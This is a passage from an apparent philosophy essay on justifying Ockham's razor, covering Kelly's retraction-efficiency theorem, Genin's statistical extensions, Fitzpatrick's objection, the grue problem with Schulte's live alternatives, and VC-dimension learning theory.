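Two learners watch the machine, which emits at most one particle a day. The Ockham learner always answers with the number of particles seen so far. The hasty learner says "one" before any particle has appeared. If ten days pass without a particle, it changes its answer to "zero" and from then on answers as the Ockham learner does. The hasty learner does best if the first particle arrives within the ten days and worst if it arrives later.

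| Particles that ever appear | Ockham learner's answers | Retractions | Hasty learner's answers, worst case | Retractions | Hasty learner's answers, best case | Retractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |

In every row, the hasty learner makes one more retraction in its worst case than the Ockham learner does. The extra retraction is always the change from "one" to "zero", which corresponds to the driver's U-turn. The learner can't avoid it by sticking to "one", because it would then never reach the truth if the machine emits nothing.

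In the one-particle row, the hasty learner's first answer is correct. In the worst case, it abandons that answer and later returns to it, so it retracts twice, while the Ockham learner retracts once. A learner can therefore do worse by choosing a complex theory even when that theory is true.

The learners differ less clearly in how many wrong answers they give. If no particle ever appears, the Ockham learner is never wrong, while the hasty learner is wrong for ten days. But a particle could first appear after a million days, and both learners could be wrong for nearly all of them. No learner has an upper limit on its wrong answers in any class except the one with no further effects.

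### The proof

To find the worst world in each class, Kelly imagines an opponent called Nature, who decides when each effect appears.

Suppose any learner that solves the problem has seen no particles yet. Nature holds back every particle until the learner answers "zero". The learner must eventually do so, because otherwise it would never reach the truth in a world without particles. Nature then releases one particle and holds back the rest until the learner answers "one", which it must do for the same reason. By the time the learner has given every answer from zero to n in this way, it has retracted at least n times, whatever other answers it gave in between. Nature can also delay each particle for any length of time, so the retractions can come arbitrarily late, after arbitrarily many wrong answers.

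The Ockham learner retracts only when a new particle appears, so it retracts at most n times in a world with n particles. It is efficient because Nature can force every other learner to do at least as badly.

Now suppose that a learner has seen two particles, has given no answer so far, and says "three". Nature holds back the next particle until the learner falls back to "two". The learner has then made one retraction before Nature has released another particle. Nature can force n more retractions by releasing n more particles as before, for a total of n + 1. If the learner had said "two" at first, it could have retracted only n times. This is true for every n, so the learner is strongly beaten.

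The argument for stalwartness is similar. If a learner switches from "two" to "?" when no new particle has appeared, it retracts once immediately, and Nature can still force n more retractions.

The times of retractions matter for a learner that has already broken the rule. Suppose it said "three" yesterday and has still seen only two particles. If it returns to "two" today, it retracts once. If it keeps saying "three", Nature can force the same retraction later. A learner that counted only the number of retractions would therefore have no reason to return now, but it does have one if later retractions are worse. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call the justification unstable if timing is ignored, because it would then give a reason to keep following Ockham's razor but not to return to it after a violation. This matters in practice because scientists can't always think of the simplest theory in time.

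The proof requires that effects can appear arbitrarily late. If everyone knew that all particles would arrive within ten days, Nature couldn't hold one back longer than that. In a world with one particle, the hasty learner would then have no retractions and the Ockham learner would have one. A learner could also avoid retractions by saying nothing for ten days. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson acknowledge that their definition of simplicity leaves out knowledge about the timing and order of effects. For instance, they think that if one effect always comes immediately after another, the two should count as a single effect.

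### Why not the average case?

A learner might care more about the expected number of retractions than about the worst-case number. Kelly shows in a footnote to the 2007 paper that following the razor isn't always best by this standard.

Suppose the question is only whether any particle will ever appear. The hasty learner says "yes" for ten days, switches to "no" if nothing has appeared, and returns to "yes" if a particle arrives after that. The Ockham learner says "no" until it sees a particle. Let a be the probability that no particle ever appears, b the probability that one appears within ten days, and c the probability that the first one appears later. The hasty learner retracts once in the first case, never in the second and twice in the third, so its expected number of retractions is a + 2c. The Ockham learner retracts once if a particle ever appears, so its expected number is b + c.

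| a (never) | b (within ten days) | c (later) | Hasty learner's expected retractions | Ockham learner's expected retractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Ockham learner does better exactly when b is less than 1/2. By waiting longer than ten days, the hasty learner can make c arbitrarily small. The Ockham learner is therefore sure to do at least as well as every hasty learner of this kind only if "no particles" has a prior probability of at least 1/2. But that is a prior preference for the simple answer, which Kelly wanted to avoid assuming. He concludes that Bayesians must either beg the question in this way or rule against Ockham's razor.

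This is a good reason not to justify the razor by expected retractions. It also limits the advice we can draw from the worst-case theorem. If ten similar machines had each emitted a particle within an hour, a sensible learner who wanted few retractions would expect this one to do the same. The theorem is most useful to a learner who lacks such information or doesn't trust it.

One might also object that Kelly's classes of worlds ignore timing. Suppose we separated the one-particle worlds in which the particle arrives within ten days from those in which it arrives later. In the first group, the hasty learner would make no retractions and the learner who prefers simplicity would make one. The hasty learner therefore loses in every class only because Kelly doesn't divide the worlds this way. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson defend the classes by analogy with computing, where we expect longer inputs to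 take more time, just as we expect more complex worlds to need more retractions. This defence seems fair for a learner who knows nothing about when effects will appear, but it doesn't extend to one who does.

### Learners that toss coins

The 2007 theorem covers only learners that always give the same answer to the same data. In some games, a player can improve its worst case by choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows your strategy will beat you every time if you always play rock, but only a third of the time if you choose at random. A learner might likewise hope to improve its worst case by choosing its answers at random.

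Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that the Ockham learners are still the efficient ones when learners can randomize, and that every other learner is beaten at some point. This holds for two measures of a random learner's retractions. *Expected retractions* are the average number of times the learner gives up an answer. *Retractions in chance* are the total drops in the probability of giving each answer. For example, if the probability that a learner says "zero" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, that counts as half a retraction in chance.

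Nature's strategy needs only a small change to work against a random learner. If the learner converges to the truth, its probability of giving the true answer must approach 1. Nature can therefore hold back the first particle until the learner says "zero" with a probability of, say, 0.999. It then releases the particle and waits until the learner says "one" with the same probability, so each particle still forces almost a full retraction.

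Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also consider a learner who tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between "?" and the simplest answer. This learner never gives a complex answer, but it isn't stalwart. At each toss after the first, the chance is 1 in 4 that it gave the simplest answer last time and now drops it. After nine tosses without a new particle, its expected number of retractions is two, while an Ockham learner would have made none.

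### Noisy data

In statistics the data are random, and no finite sample strictly rules out a hypothesis. For example, a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson explain how Nature's strategy might work with random data, using the question of whether the mean of some measurements is exactly zero.

If the true mean is zero, a test that converges to the truth must at some sample size return "zero" with a probability of, say, 99 percent. This probability changes only gradually with the true mean, so for some tiny nonzero mean the test still returns "zero" with a probability of 98 percent at that sample size. With enough further data from that tiny mean, the test must return "not zero" with a probability of 99 percent. The probability of "zero" has then fallen from 98 percent to at most 1 percent, which is nearly a full retraction in chance. The tiny mean plays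 the same role as a particle that arrives late.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common statistical method, behaves in this way in an example from Kelly's 2005 paper. BIC scores a model by its fit to the data, minus a penalty for each adjustable number in the model. Kelly applied it to pairs of measurements whose true means were 0.05 and 0.005, and asked how many of the two means were nonzero. With about 200 observations, BIC tended to select the model in which both were zero. At about 30,000 it switched to one nonzero mean, and in the millions it switched to two. It moved from the simplest answer to the most complex, changing once for each nonzero mean.

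Kelly and Mayo-Wilson left a general theorem for statistics to future work. A statistical method inevitably gives a mixture of simple and complex answers, so it can follow the razor only approximately. The philosopher Konstantin Genin took up the problem with Kelly in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017). The paper characterises the statistical questions that a learner can answer in the limit.

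Genin's later result concerns a particular kind of retraction rather than the total number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* illustrates it with ravens. Suppose that a learner has seen only black ravens and says that some raven is not black. If black ravens keep appearing, it must eventually say that all ravens are black. If a white raven then turns up, it must return to its first answer. Its first change of mind was therefore from a true answer to a false one, which is called a *regressive* change. A learner who says "all ravens are black" until it sees a white one changes its mind only from a false answer to a true one. Avoiding regressive changes is a weaker requirement than avoiding retractions in general, since it allows a learner to move from one false answer to another. But it is harder to object to, because giving up a true answer for a false one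 is not progress.

In statistics, the equivalent of a regressive change is a drop in the probability of giving the true answer as the sample grows. Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* describes a test of a migraine drug that has a better than 50 percent chance of detecting a real benefit with 100 patients, but only a 40 percent chance with 150.

Standard tests can do this. Suppose we call a coin biased toward heads only if a fair coin would give at least as many heads less than 5 percent of the time. With five, six or seven tosses, every toss must be heads, but with eight, seven heads are enough. If the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, the chance of detecting the bias falls from 33 percent with five tosses to 26 percent with six and 21 percent with seven, then rises to 50 percent with eight.

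Genin calls a method *α-progressive* if its chance of giving the true answer never falls by more than α as the sample grows, whichever answer is true. He proves that typical problems have an α-progressive method for every α above zero. He also proves that every α-progressive method must follow a probabilistic version of Ockham's razor.

The test of the mean shows why we should expect this. Suppose the test starts by favouring complexity and returns "not zero" with 90 percent probability. If the mean is tiny but not zero, this answer is true. But the test must converge to "zero" when the mean is exactly zero, so for a small enough mean its chance of returning "not zero" will fall to about 2 percent before it rises again. A test that starts by favouring "zero" avoids this large fall.

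Elliott Sober and others had doubted that Kelly's kind of argument could apply to real statistical inference, and Genin's theorems are a substantial answer. They are weaker than the 2007 theorem in one way, because Genin proves that progressive methods must follow the razor, but not that every method that follows the razor is progressive. They also don't guarantee a high chance of giving the true answer at any particular sample size.

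### Whether an aircraft will fly tomorrow

Kelly suggested that his argument may be the only non-circular justification of the razor. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* mentions this suggestion but concludes that serious difficulties remain in finding such a justification.

In *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, Fitzpatrick (2013) accepts that Kelly has shown something about the benefits of preferring simplicity, and that avoiding retractions isn't a purely practical concern. But he objects that the argument gives us no reason to trust the chosen theory's predictions.

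When we board an aircraft, we rely on accepted theories of aerodynamics. A rival theory could agree with everything observed so far but predict that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If simplicity is our only reason for preferring the accepted theory, then a justification of simplicity should give us some confidence that the aircraft will stay up. Kelly's theorem shows that choosing the accepted theory avoids a possible extra retraction. But the theorem holds equally well in worlds where aircraft do fall tomorrow, so it doesn't give us that confidence.

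The particle machine illustrates the same point. After seeing two particles, the Ockham learner concludes that there will be no more. The theorem doesn't tell you how likely a third is to appear tomorrow. It is even consistent with the Ockham learner being wrong for any length of time in every class where a particle is still to come.

Fitzpatrick borrows this criticism from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who made it against Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists should prefer bold theories that have survived attempts to refute them, but he denied that surviving past tests made a theory's future predictions more reliable. Salmon objected that this leaves people with no reason to use the best-tested theory, rather than another unrefuted one, when they build bridges or prescribe medicines.

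Kelly thinks a scientist should believe the theories the razor selects. As Fitzpatrick explains Kelly's view, a scientist who never takes her own theories seriously either never settles on the truth or takes longer to do so, so belief is part of an efficient search. Fitzpatrick replies that this justifies belief only as a means to reaching the truth in the long run. It doesn't show that the theory the razor selects will predict better tomorrow than one picked at random from those that fit the data.

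One of two further replies that Fitzpatrick considers on Kelly's behalf is that what Fitzpatrick asks for may be impossible. Hume's problem is still unsolved, and every attempt to show that simple theories are more probable has assumed that they are. This reply fits the view on Kelly's university web page, which he takes from computer science, that a procedure is justified by the demonstrable fact that "no other method could do better". Fitzpatrick agrees that no satisfactory theory of inductive support exists. But he thinks prediction is so central to science that an account without it doesn't solve the original problem, just as an answer to scepticism about the external world would fail if it gave us no grounds for believing that we have hands.

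The other reply is that a learner could have degrees of confidence and update them by Bayes' rule. Kelly's argument would justify a prior chosen to reach the truth efficiently, and that prior would give odds for tomorrow. Fitzpatrick answers that the learner would have these odds because they help it reach the truth efficiently in the long run, and that this is no reason to think they are accurate for tomorrow. The calculation of expected retractions supports him, since the Ockham learner did better on average only when the simple answer was probable enough to begin with.

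Fitzpatrick's objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it means the theorem can justify a policy for an inquiry that continues until it finds the truth, but not a prediction that someone must act on before then. A developer who must decide today whether to release a trained agent needs such a prediction.

The theorem also assumes that the learner is certain to reach the truth eventually, given its background assumptions. Fitzpatrick doubts that scientists are often in that position. They can't be if two theories agree on all possible observations, and Kelly accepts that his razor can't be used to choose between such theories.

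Fitzpatrick suggests that we may not need to rely on simplicity so heavily. Sober has argued that when scientists appear to rely on simplicity, they are often relying on background knowledge of their subject, which is close to Norton's view of comets and tides. Our confidence in the aircraft would then come from what we know about air and wings, and would not have to come from Kelly's theorem.

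## Whether Kelly's theorem escapes the choice of language

In Kelly's theorem, which answer counts as simplest depends on which hypotheses the learner considers possible. Changing languages can shorten a theory, but it doesn't seem to change how many times a learner can be forced to retract. In 2005, Kelly called his notion of simplicity "grue-proof", and he was right that renaming things has no effect on it. But a grue speaker can draw up a list of possibilities on which "all emeralds are grue" is the simplest answer.

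### Simplicity as a property of a problem

The raw data must be sorted into particles before a learner can count them, so Kelly gives a more general definition of complexity. A problem consists of a set of possible worlds and a question. Each world is an endless sequence of observations, and the question divides the worlds into answers. Nature can *force* the sequence "A, then B" if, for every learner that is sure to reach the truth eventually, there is a possible world in which it gives the answer A and later the answer B. Roughly, a world is more complex if it lies further along the chains of answers that Nature can force.

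For example, suppose any sequence of green and blue emeralds is possible, and the question is whether every emerald will be green. Nature can force "yes, then no", as with the particles, by showing green emeralds until the learner says "yes" and then showing a blue one. Nature can't force "no, then yes", because a learner who says "yes" until it sees a blue emerald never switches from "no" to "yes". So "yes" is the simpler answer. For the particle machine, the general definition agrees with the earlier method of counting particles.

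Kelly and Genin later restated the idea in terms of what observations can establish. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations will prove it, and *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite set will disprove it. "Some emerald is not green" is verifiable, and "all emeralds are green" is refutable. In topology, the mathematical theory of such properties, verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets and refutable ones to closed sets.

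Kelly and Genin, in *Simplicity and Scientific Questions*, call A simpler than B if A could be true in a world where B is false but no observation ever refutes B. By this definition, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "some emerald is not green". If all emeralds are green, the second claim is false, but we never refute it, since a blue emerald could always come later. Nothing is simpler than "all emeralds are green", because if it is false, an emerald of another color will refute it. So "all emeralds are green and all rubies are red" is not simpler than "all emeralds are green". If we instead called A at least as simple as B whenever every observation that refutes B also refutes A, the longer theory would be at least as simple as the shorter one, and adding claims could never make a theory less simple.

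A theory can be simpler in this sense without positing fewer things. Oliver Schulte, who developed the approach with Kelly, gives an example from particle physics in *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 1999). A physicist who wants few retractions should not posit a detectable particle before anyone has detected it. But if she is asking which reactions between particles are possible, she should, for the same reason, assume that only the reactions seen so far can occur. The conservation laws that fit this assumption sometimes require hidden particles.

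### Why renaming changes nothing

Suppose one laboratory reports each emerald as green or blue, and another reports it as grue or bleen. We can adapt any learner from the first laboratory to the second by translating the incoming reports into "green" and "blue" and translating the learner's answers back into the grue language. The adapted learner changes its answers on the same days as the original. We can also translate in the other direction, so the best possible worst case is the same in both laboratories.

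Kelly adds that the observations could even arrive as bits in a scrambled code, mixed with much irrelevant information. Schulte (1999) explains the invariance in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*. His results depend only on which observations entail which hypotheses, and an acceptable translation preserves entailment.

A prior based on program length lacks this property, since it can favour either hypothesis depending on whether the instruments report green and blue or grue and bleen. Kelly objects that a convention for reporting data can't indicate what lies behind the data.

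His own razor therefore passes the re-encoding test, and it still ranks some hypotheses that fit the data above others. Kelly and Schulte compare each hypothesis with the other *live alternatives*, the hypotheses that an inquiry treats as possible. Two hypotheses can have different places in that set even if the words in them are symmetric. The razor can therefore distinguish between such hypotheses even though Goodman's argument relies on a perfect symmetry between the definitions of "green" and "grue", as Norton points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2003).

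### Three sets of live alternatives

Suppose we examine one emerald a day, and all of them have been green so far. "Grue at day t" now means green before day t and blue from day t onwards. Schulte judges a learner by three standards:

1. It reaches the truth eventually, whichever live alternative is true.
2. It is fast, meaning that no other such learner reaches the truth sooner in one case without being later in another.
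3. It has the fewest possible retractions in the worst case.

If the only alternatives are "all green" and "grue at day 10", neither has an advantage. Swapping the colour words from day 10 onwards swaps the two hypotheses and leaves the problem unchanged, so no rule that is independent of how the colours are named can prefer one of them. A learner can avoid retractions by waiting for day 10. A learner who picks either hypothesis before then retracts at most once, and reaches the truth sooner if the guess is right. A developer choosing between "go right" and "reach the coin" is in much the same position until the coin moves.

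Adding more dates doesn't favour "all green" as long as there is a last one. If grue is possible at each of days 1 to 10, a learner can still wait for day 10. Fast learners who start with either "all green" or "grue at day 10" retract at most once. Schulte proves that every other fast learner risks two retractions. For example, a learner who starts with "grue at day 9" and sees a green emerald that day must then choose between "all green" and "grue at day 10", and may be wrong again.

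The result changes if "grue at day t" is a live hypothesis for every t. No number of green emeralds can now prove that all are green, so a learner who waits for proof may wait forever. A learner who says "all green" retracts at most once, because only a blue emerald would make it retract, and the day that emerald appears reveals which grue hypothesis is true. A learner who starts with "grue at day 10" must give up that answer if the tenth emerald is green, and must eventually say "all green" if green emeralds keep coming. A later blue emerald, say on day 50, can then force a second retraction.

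Schulte credits Kelly with first noticing this difference. With this set of alternatives, the only learner that meets all three standards says "all green" from the start until a blue emerald turns up. A learner that doesn't need to be fast can wait any finite time before saying "all green", but it still shouldn't try a grue hypothesis first. A grue speaker with the same alternatives gets the same advice, which in her language is to predict emeralds that are grue before day 10 and bleen afterwards.

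But she could also draw up a set of alternatives in her own vocabulary, just as we did in ours. Her main hypothesis would be that all emeralds are grue at day 10. Under each rival hypothesis, emeralds would be grue before some other day and bleen from then on. The table gives English translations of some of these hypotheses.

| Hypothesis in the grue language | Colours in English |
|---|---|
| Always grue | Green on days 1–9, then blue |
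| Switch to bleen on day 7 | Green on days 1–6, blue on days 7–9, then green |
| Switch to bleen on day 10 | Always green |
| Switch to bleen on day 15 | Green on days 1–9, blue on days 10–14, then green |

"All green" is still a possible answer, but it is now one of the answers that involve a switch. A learner who starts with "all green" may see a blue emerald on day 10, and must then eventually say "always grue". If a green emerald appears on day 15, the learner has to retract again. A learner who starts with "always grue" retracts at most once, because the first bleen emerald reveals when the switch happened. The reasoning that favoured "all green" therefore now favours "always grue", on the same evidence.

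| Live alternatives | Retractions if the learner waits for proof | Most retractions if it starts with "all green" | Most retractions if it starts with "grue at day 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All green, or grue at day 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All green, or grue at any day | May never answer | 1 | 2 |
| Always grue (at day 10), or a switch from grue to bleen on any day | May never answer | 2 | 1 |

### Chart's objection

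The philosopher David Chart made this objection in a 2000 reply to Schulte. His riddle used "gruegr" predicates, which apply to emeralds that are green up to some point, blue for a while, and then green for good. In that riddle, Schulte's standards select "all emeralds are grue" after a run of green emeralds. Chart concluded that "means-ends epistemology does not resolve Goodman's problem", and that we should ask about the set of alternatives in which a hypothesis appears.

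Schulte's response, *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously* (2000), accepts that Chart's construction is correct. Schulte even counts it in his own favour, as proof that his method isn't biased toward green. He argues that we should distinguish between choosing a hypothesis from a set of alternatives and deciding which alternatives to take seriously. His theory is only about the first. He had used the grue hypotheses in his riddle because they appear in Goodman's writings, and he didn't claim they were simpler or better than others. In his view, the claim that some evidence supports a hypothesis is incomplete unless we also say what the alternatives are.

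Schulte leaves open whether simplicity, testability, aesthetic appeal or historical context should decide which alternatives we take seriously. If simplicity should, we need a measure of it before we can use the retraction argument, and the obvious measures depend on a language. Schulte has explained why someone with his set of alternatives should predict green emeralds, but Goodman would ask why we should start with that set.

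An inquirer who can't decide between the last two sets in the table could accept both. She would then risk two retractions if she started with either "all green" or "grue at day 10". Her best policy would be to make no prediction until day 10 and then assume that the colour seen that day will continue. She would have to retract at most once. For Goodman's emeralds, this would mean making no prediction until 2030.

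She could also stop treating day 10 as special. Suppose the emeralds start out green and can change colour at most twice, on any days. Starting with "all green" now leads to at most two retractions, while starting with "grue at day 10" can lead to three. Schulte proves that green also wins with a higher limit on changes. He adds that green and blue are merely convenient terms for describing the possibilities, since a grue speaker can describe the same ones. She can, but if she applied the phrase "at most two changes" to grue and bleen, she would get a different set of possibilities, on which grue would win.

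### The question and the observations

Kelly thinks simplicity should depend on the question. He takes problems as given, as computer scientists do when they look for efficient algorithms. If we test any exact law against its denial, the law is the simple answer, because observations can refute it but never prove it. Kelly points out that this fits the practice of statisticians, who use an exact hypothesis as the null hypothesis, the one they assume until the data count against it.

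However, "all emeralds are grue at day 10" is an exact law too. Suppose that any sequence of colours is possible, and that somebody asks separately whether all emeralds are green and whether all are grue at day 10. By Schulte's standards, a fast learner should answer "yes" to both from the first day, although the two laws contradict each other about day 10. If we combine the questions into one (all green, all grue, or neither), the learner can no longer give contradictory answers, and it again has the fewest retractions if it waits for day 10.

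A question can also be too coarse for simplicity to help. Suppose we ask only whether the particle machine will emit an even or an odd number of particles. New particles can force the learner to alternate between "even" and "odd" any number of times, and neither answer is simpler overall. If we ask for the exact number, the learner can go from zero to one to two without ever returning to an answer it gave up. Kelly and Genin report a result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that any problem solvable in the limit has a finer version that is solvable without such returns. Kelly and Genin add that every learner who avoids returns follows their version of Ockham's razor. These results give us some reason to prefer one question to another, but they don't determine which worlds we should consider possible.

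The available observations also matter. In *The Topology of Empirical Simplicity*, Kelly and Genin consider an alarm that may or may not ring one day. We can observe that it has rung or that it has not rung yet, so "it will never ring" is the simple answer. If opening the case always showed whether the alarm would ever ring, we could prove either answer, and a learner could wait for proof without risking a retraction. Kelly and Genin therefore treat the set of possible observations as part of the problem, and their *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity* calls it the *information basis*.

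Their results on avoiding reversals depend on the exact information basis, even when two bases make the same hypotheses verifiable. The problem has to specify what counts as a single observation. The re-encoding test also held this fixed.

Curve fitting shows how adding a family of hypotheses can change the advice. Suppose a scientist takes increasingly precise measurements of a law. If she considers only polynomials, she can start with the lowest degree and move up when the data force her to. If she also considers sums of sines and cosines, new data can force her to a more complex hypothesis in either family. Kelly and Genin describe two policies for this case, which they associate with the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. One is to choose the family with fewer free parameters, and the other is to choose the family that the data forced her to adjust least recently. They conclude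 that no policy here limits reversals to those that the data could force on every learner.

### Choosing alternatives and choosing words

Choosing a set of live alternatives differs from choosing a language. A speaker of English and a speaker of the grue language can consider the same set, and Kelly's theorem then has the same implications for both. If they disagree about the set, they disagree about what could happen, and facts can help settle that. For example, a geologist might know of a process that turns some emeralds blue, or have good reason to think none exists. Neither would show that "green" is a simpler word than "grue". Other justifications of the razor also need a choice of this kind, as when a statistician chooses a sequence of hypothesis classes before seeing the data.

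But no useful set of alternatives can be neutral between green and every version of grue. A neutral set would have to stay the same if we swapped green and blue on any days we liked. By choosing the right days, we can turn any sequence of colours into any other, so a neutral set that includes one sequence must include them all. No learner is then sure to find the true sequence. A learner gives one answer to each finite record of observations, so we could number all its possible answers, but there are too many possible sequences to number. Full neutrality about priors caused a similar problem, since it led to a learner that never learned.

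Any set of sequences that a learner can work with therefore rules out some that would look ordinary in another vocabulary. The usual set ("all green, or one switch to blue") looks natural to us partly because we speak English. Kelly, Genin and Lin (2014), in *A Topological Theory of Empirical Simplicity*, quote the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between describing how people customarily reason and showing that the custom is valid. Similarly, the fact that scientists customarily ignore gruegr hypotheses doesn't show that they should.

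So the choice of alternatives has much the same effect as the choice of a language, but it is easier to defend because it amounts to a claim about the world, which people with different vocabularies can understand, dispute and correct. For emeralds, the claim is that a lasting change to blue could happen on any day, while a change that reverses itself on day 10 could not happen. We can support this with what we know about minerals. But that knowledge comes from earlier inductions, so we face the same regress as in Norton's account.

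Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, favours this approach in *Occam's Razor* but finds some of its definitions, including that of complexity, not yet compelling. He expects that Kelly and his collaborators can fix them. Better definitions may well help with problems like the one about polynomials and sines, but they can't supply a neutral set of alternatives, because the argument about swapping colours applies however we define complexity.

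## The argument from simple classes in statistical learning theory

Statistical learning theory is the standard mathematical account of when good performance on training data carries over to new data. Like Kelly's theorem, it starts from a given set of live alternatives, here called a *hypothesis class*. Sterkenburg argues in two papers that the theory can justify a form of Ockham's razor, as long as "simple" describes classes and not the hypotheses in them.

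### Why a good record can mislead

Sterkenburg imagines conservationists who want to count the seabass that swim past an underwater camera. They sort some photographs by hand into "seabass" and "not seabass", and record two numbers for each, the size of the main object and the average brightness. Each photograph is then a point in a square. A hypothesis divides the square into a seabass region and the rest.

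The theory assumes that all the photographs, old and new, are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution D. The *true risk* of a hypothesis h is the probability that it mislabels a new photograph, L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y], where X is the photograph and Y its correct label. Its *empirical error*, L_S(h), is the fraction of the training photographs S that it mislabels.

If we pick one hypothesis in advance, its empirical error approaches its true risk as the sample grows. But a learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample, so a low empirical error can be due to luck. If 1,024 people label ten photographs by tossing coins, we should expect about one of them to get all ten right. That person's labels for new photographs will be wrong half the time.

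To rule this out, the empirical errors of all the hypotheses in the class must be close to their true risks at the same time. A class H has *uniform convergence* if, for every margin ε and every failure probability δ, there is a sample size beyond which

P[ |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same sample size works for every distribution D.

Uniform convergence justifies *empirical risk minimization*, the rule of choosing a hypothesis with the fewest training errors. Let ĥ be the learner's choice and h* the best hypothesis in the class. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

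L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L_D(h*) + 2ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because no hypothesis in the class has fewer training errors than ĥ. The true risk of ĥ is therefore close to the lowest in the class. Uniform convergence also makes the training error of ĥ a close estimate of its true risk.

### Capacity and the fundamental theorem

Whether a class has uniform convergence depends on how many patterns of labels it can produce. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives those labels. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. It is the standard measure of *capacity* for problems with two labels.

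The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the VC dimension of several simple classes. Threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it lies below some threshold and 0 otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can never label the smaller of two numbers 0 and the larger 1. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have a VC dimension of 4. Each of these classes contains infinitely many hypotheses, so capacity isn't the number of hypotheses in a class.

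The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* connects capacity with success:

H has uniform convergence ⇔ H is learnable ⇔ VCdim(H) is finite.

"Learnable" means that some method gets within ε of the best hypothesis in H with probability at least 1 − δ, using a sample size that doesn't depend on D. If any method can do this, empirical risk minimization can. The required sample size is (VCdim(H) + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors.

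Infinite capacity prevents learning. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put it, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Suppose a class shatters 2m points and the learner sees the labels of m of them. For every labelling of the other m, some hypothesis in the class fits both it and the labels seen, so the sample gives no information about the other labels.

If a class has finite capacity, the number of patterns it can produce grows much more slowly than the number of possible labellings as the sample grows. A class with a VC dimension of 3 can produce at most 166,751 patterns on 100 points, out of about 10^30 possible labellings. So it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample well by luck.

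### The same capacity in every vocabulary

The capacity of a class does not change when its hypotheses are re-encoded. For example, suppose a class contains only "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and each hypothesis labels emeralds by colour. This class has the same capacity however the two hypotheses are described.

| Emerald first examined | "All green", in English | "All grue", in English | "All green", in the grue language | "All grue", in the grue language |
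|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before T | green | green | grue | grue |
| At T or later | green | blue | bleen | grue |

In both vocabularies, the hypotheses agree about the earlier emeralds and disagree about the later ones. The class can give a later emerald either label, but it produces at most two of the four possible label patterns on any pair of emeralds, so its VC dimension is 1 in both English and the grue language. In general, a reversible change of labels preserves VC dimension because it turns different patterns into different patterns, which leaves their number unchanged.

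Capacity depends on what counts as one observation. If we treated each pair of photographs as a single data point, the VC dimension would shrink, but so would the sample. Sterkenburg points out that the relation between capacity and sample size in the theorem would still hold.

This robustness also means that capacity can't rank single hypotheses, because a class with one member has a VC dimension of 0 whether that member is "all green" or "all grue". Nor can it decide between the two larger sets of alternatives from Schulte's debate with Chart, because "green, with at most one switch to blue" and "grue, with at most one switch to bleen" both have a VC dimension of 1.

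Earlier writers often did not distinguish clearly between a simple class and a class of simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who connected short descriptions with credibility in 1978. Only a limited number of hypotheses can have short descriptions, so a class of them must be small, and small classes have good guarantees. But Pearl added that any other class of the same size would have worked as well. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later made the same point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects small classes of hypotheses with long descriptions and has a parallel guarantee.

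### One parameter, infinite capacity

Scientists often measure the simplicity of a family of curves by counting its adjustable numbers, or parameters. This count equals the VC dimension for many families, including the thresholds, intervals and rectangles above, but sine curves are the standard exception.

Let the rule with parameter θ label a number x as 1 if sin(θx) is positive and as 0 otherwise. Four values of θ are enough to shatter the points 7/32 and 11/32.

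| θ | Label of 7/32 | Label of 11/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2π | 1 | 1 |
| 4π | 1 | 0 |
| 8π | 0 | 1 |
| 16π | 0 | 0 |

These points follow a hint in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's exercises. In binary, 7/32 is 0.00111 and 11/32 is 0.01011. With θ = 2π, a point's label is 1 if its first binary digit is 0, and 0 if that digit is 1. Each doubling of θ moves the rule to the next digit. To shatter any number of points, we encode every possible pattern of labels in their digits, one pattern per position, and then choose the θ that produces the pattern we want, so this one-parameter family has infinite VC dimension.

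Thresholds also have one parameter, but their VC dimension is 1. The number of parameters depends on how we write a family down. We could write a threshold as the sum of two numbers, or combine the four numbers that define a rectangle into one by interleaving their digits. Neither change affects which labellings the family can produce.

Not everyone considers low capacity a kind of simplicity. Vapnik took the razor to be about the number of parameters, and suggested that the theory of inference should perhaps discard the razor. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the electrical engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni preferred to say that learners trade fit against "something else". Sterkenburg replies that a family which can fit almost any data is complex in a natural sense. The guarantees are the same whatever we call the property, so the dispute matters little.

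### Keep the class simple

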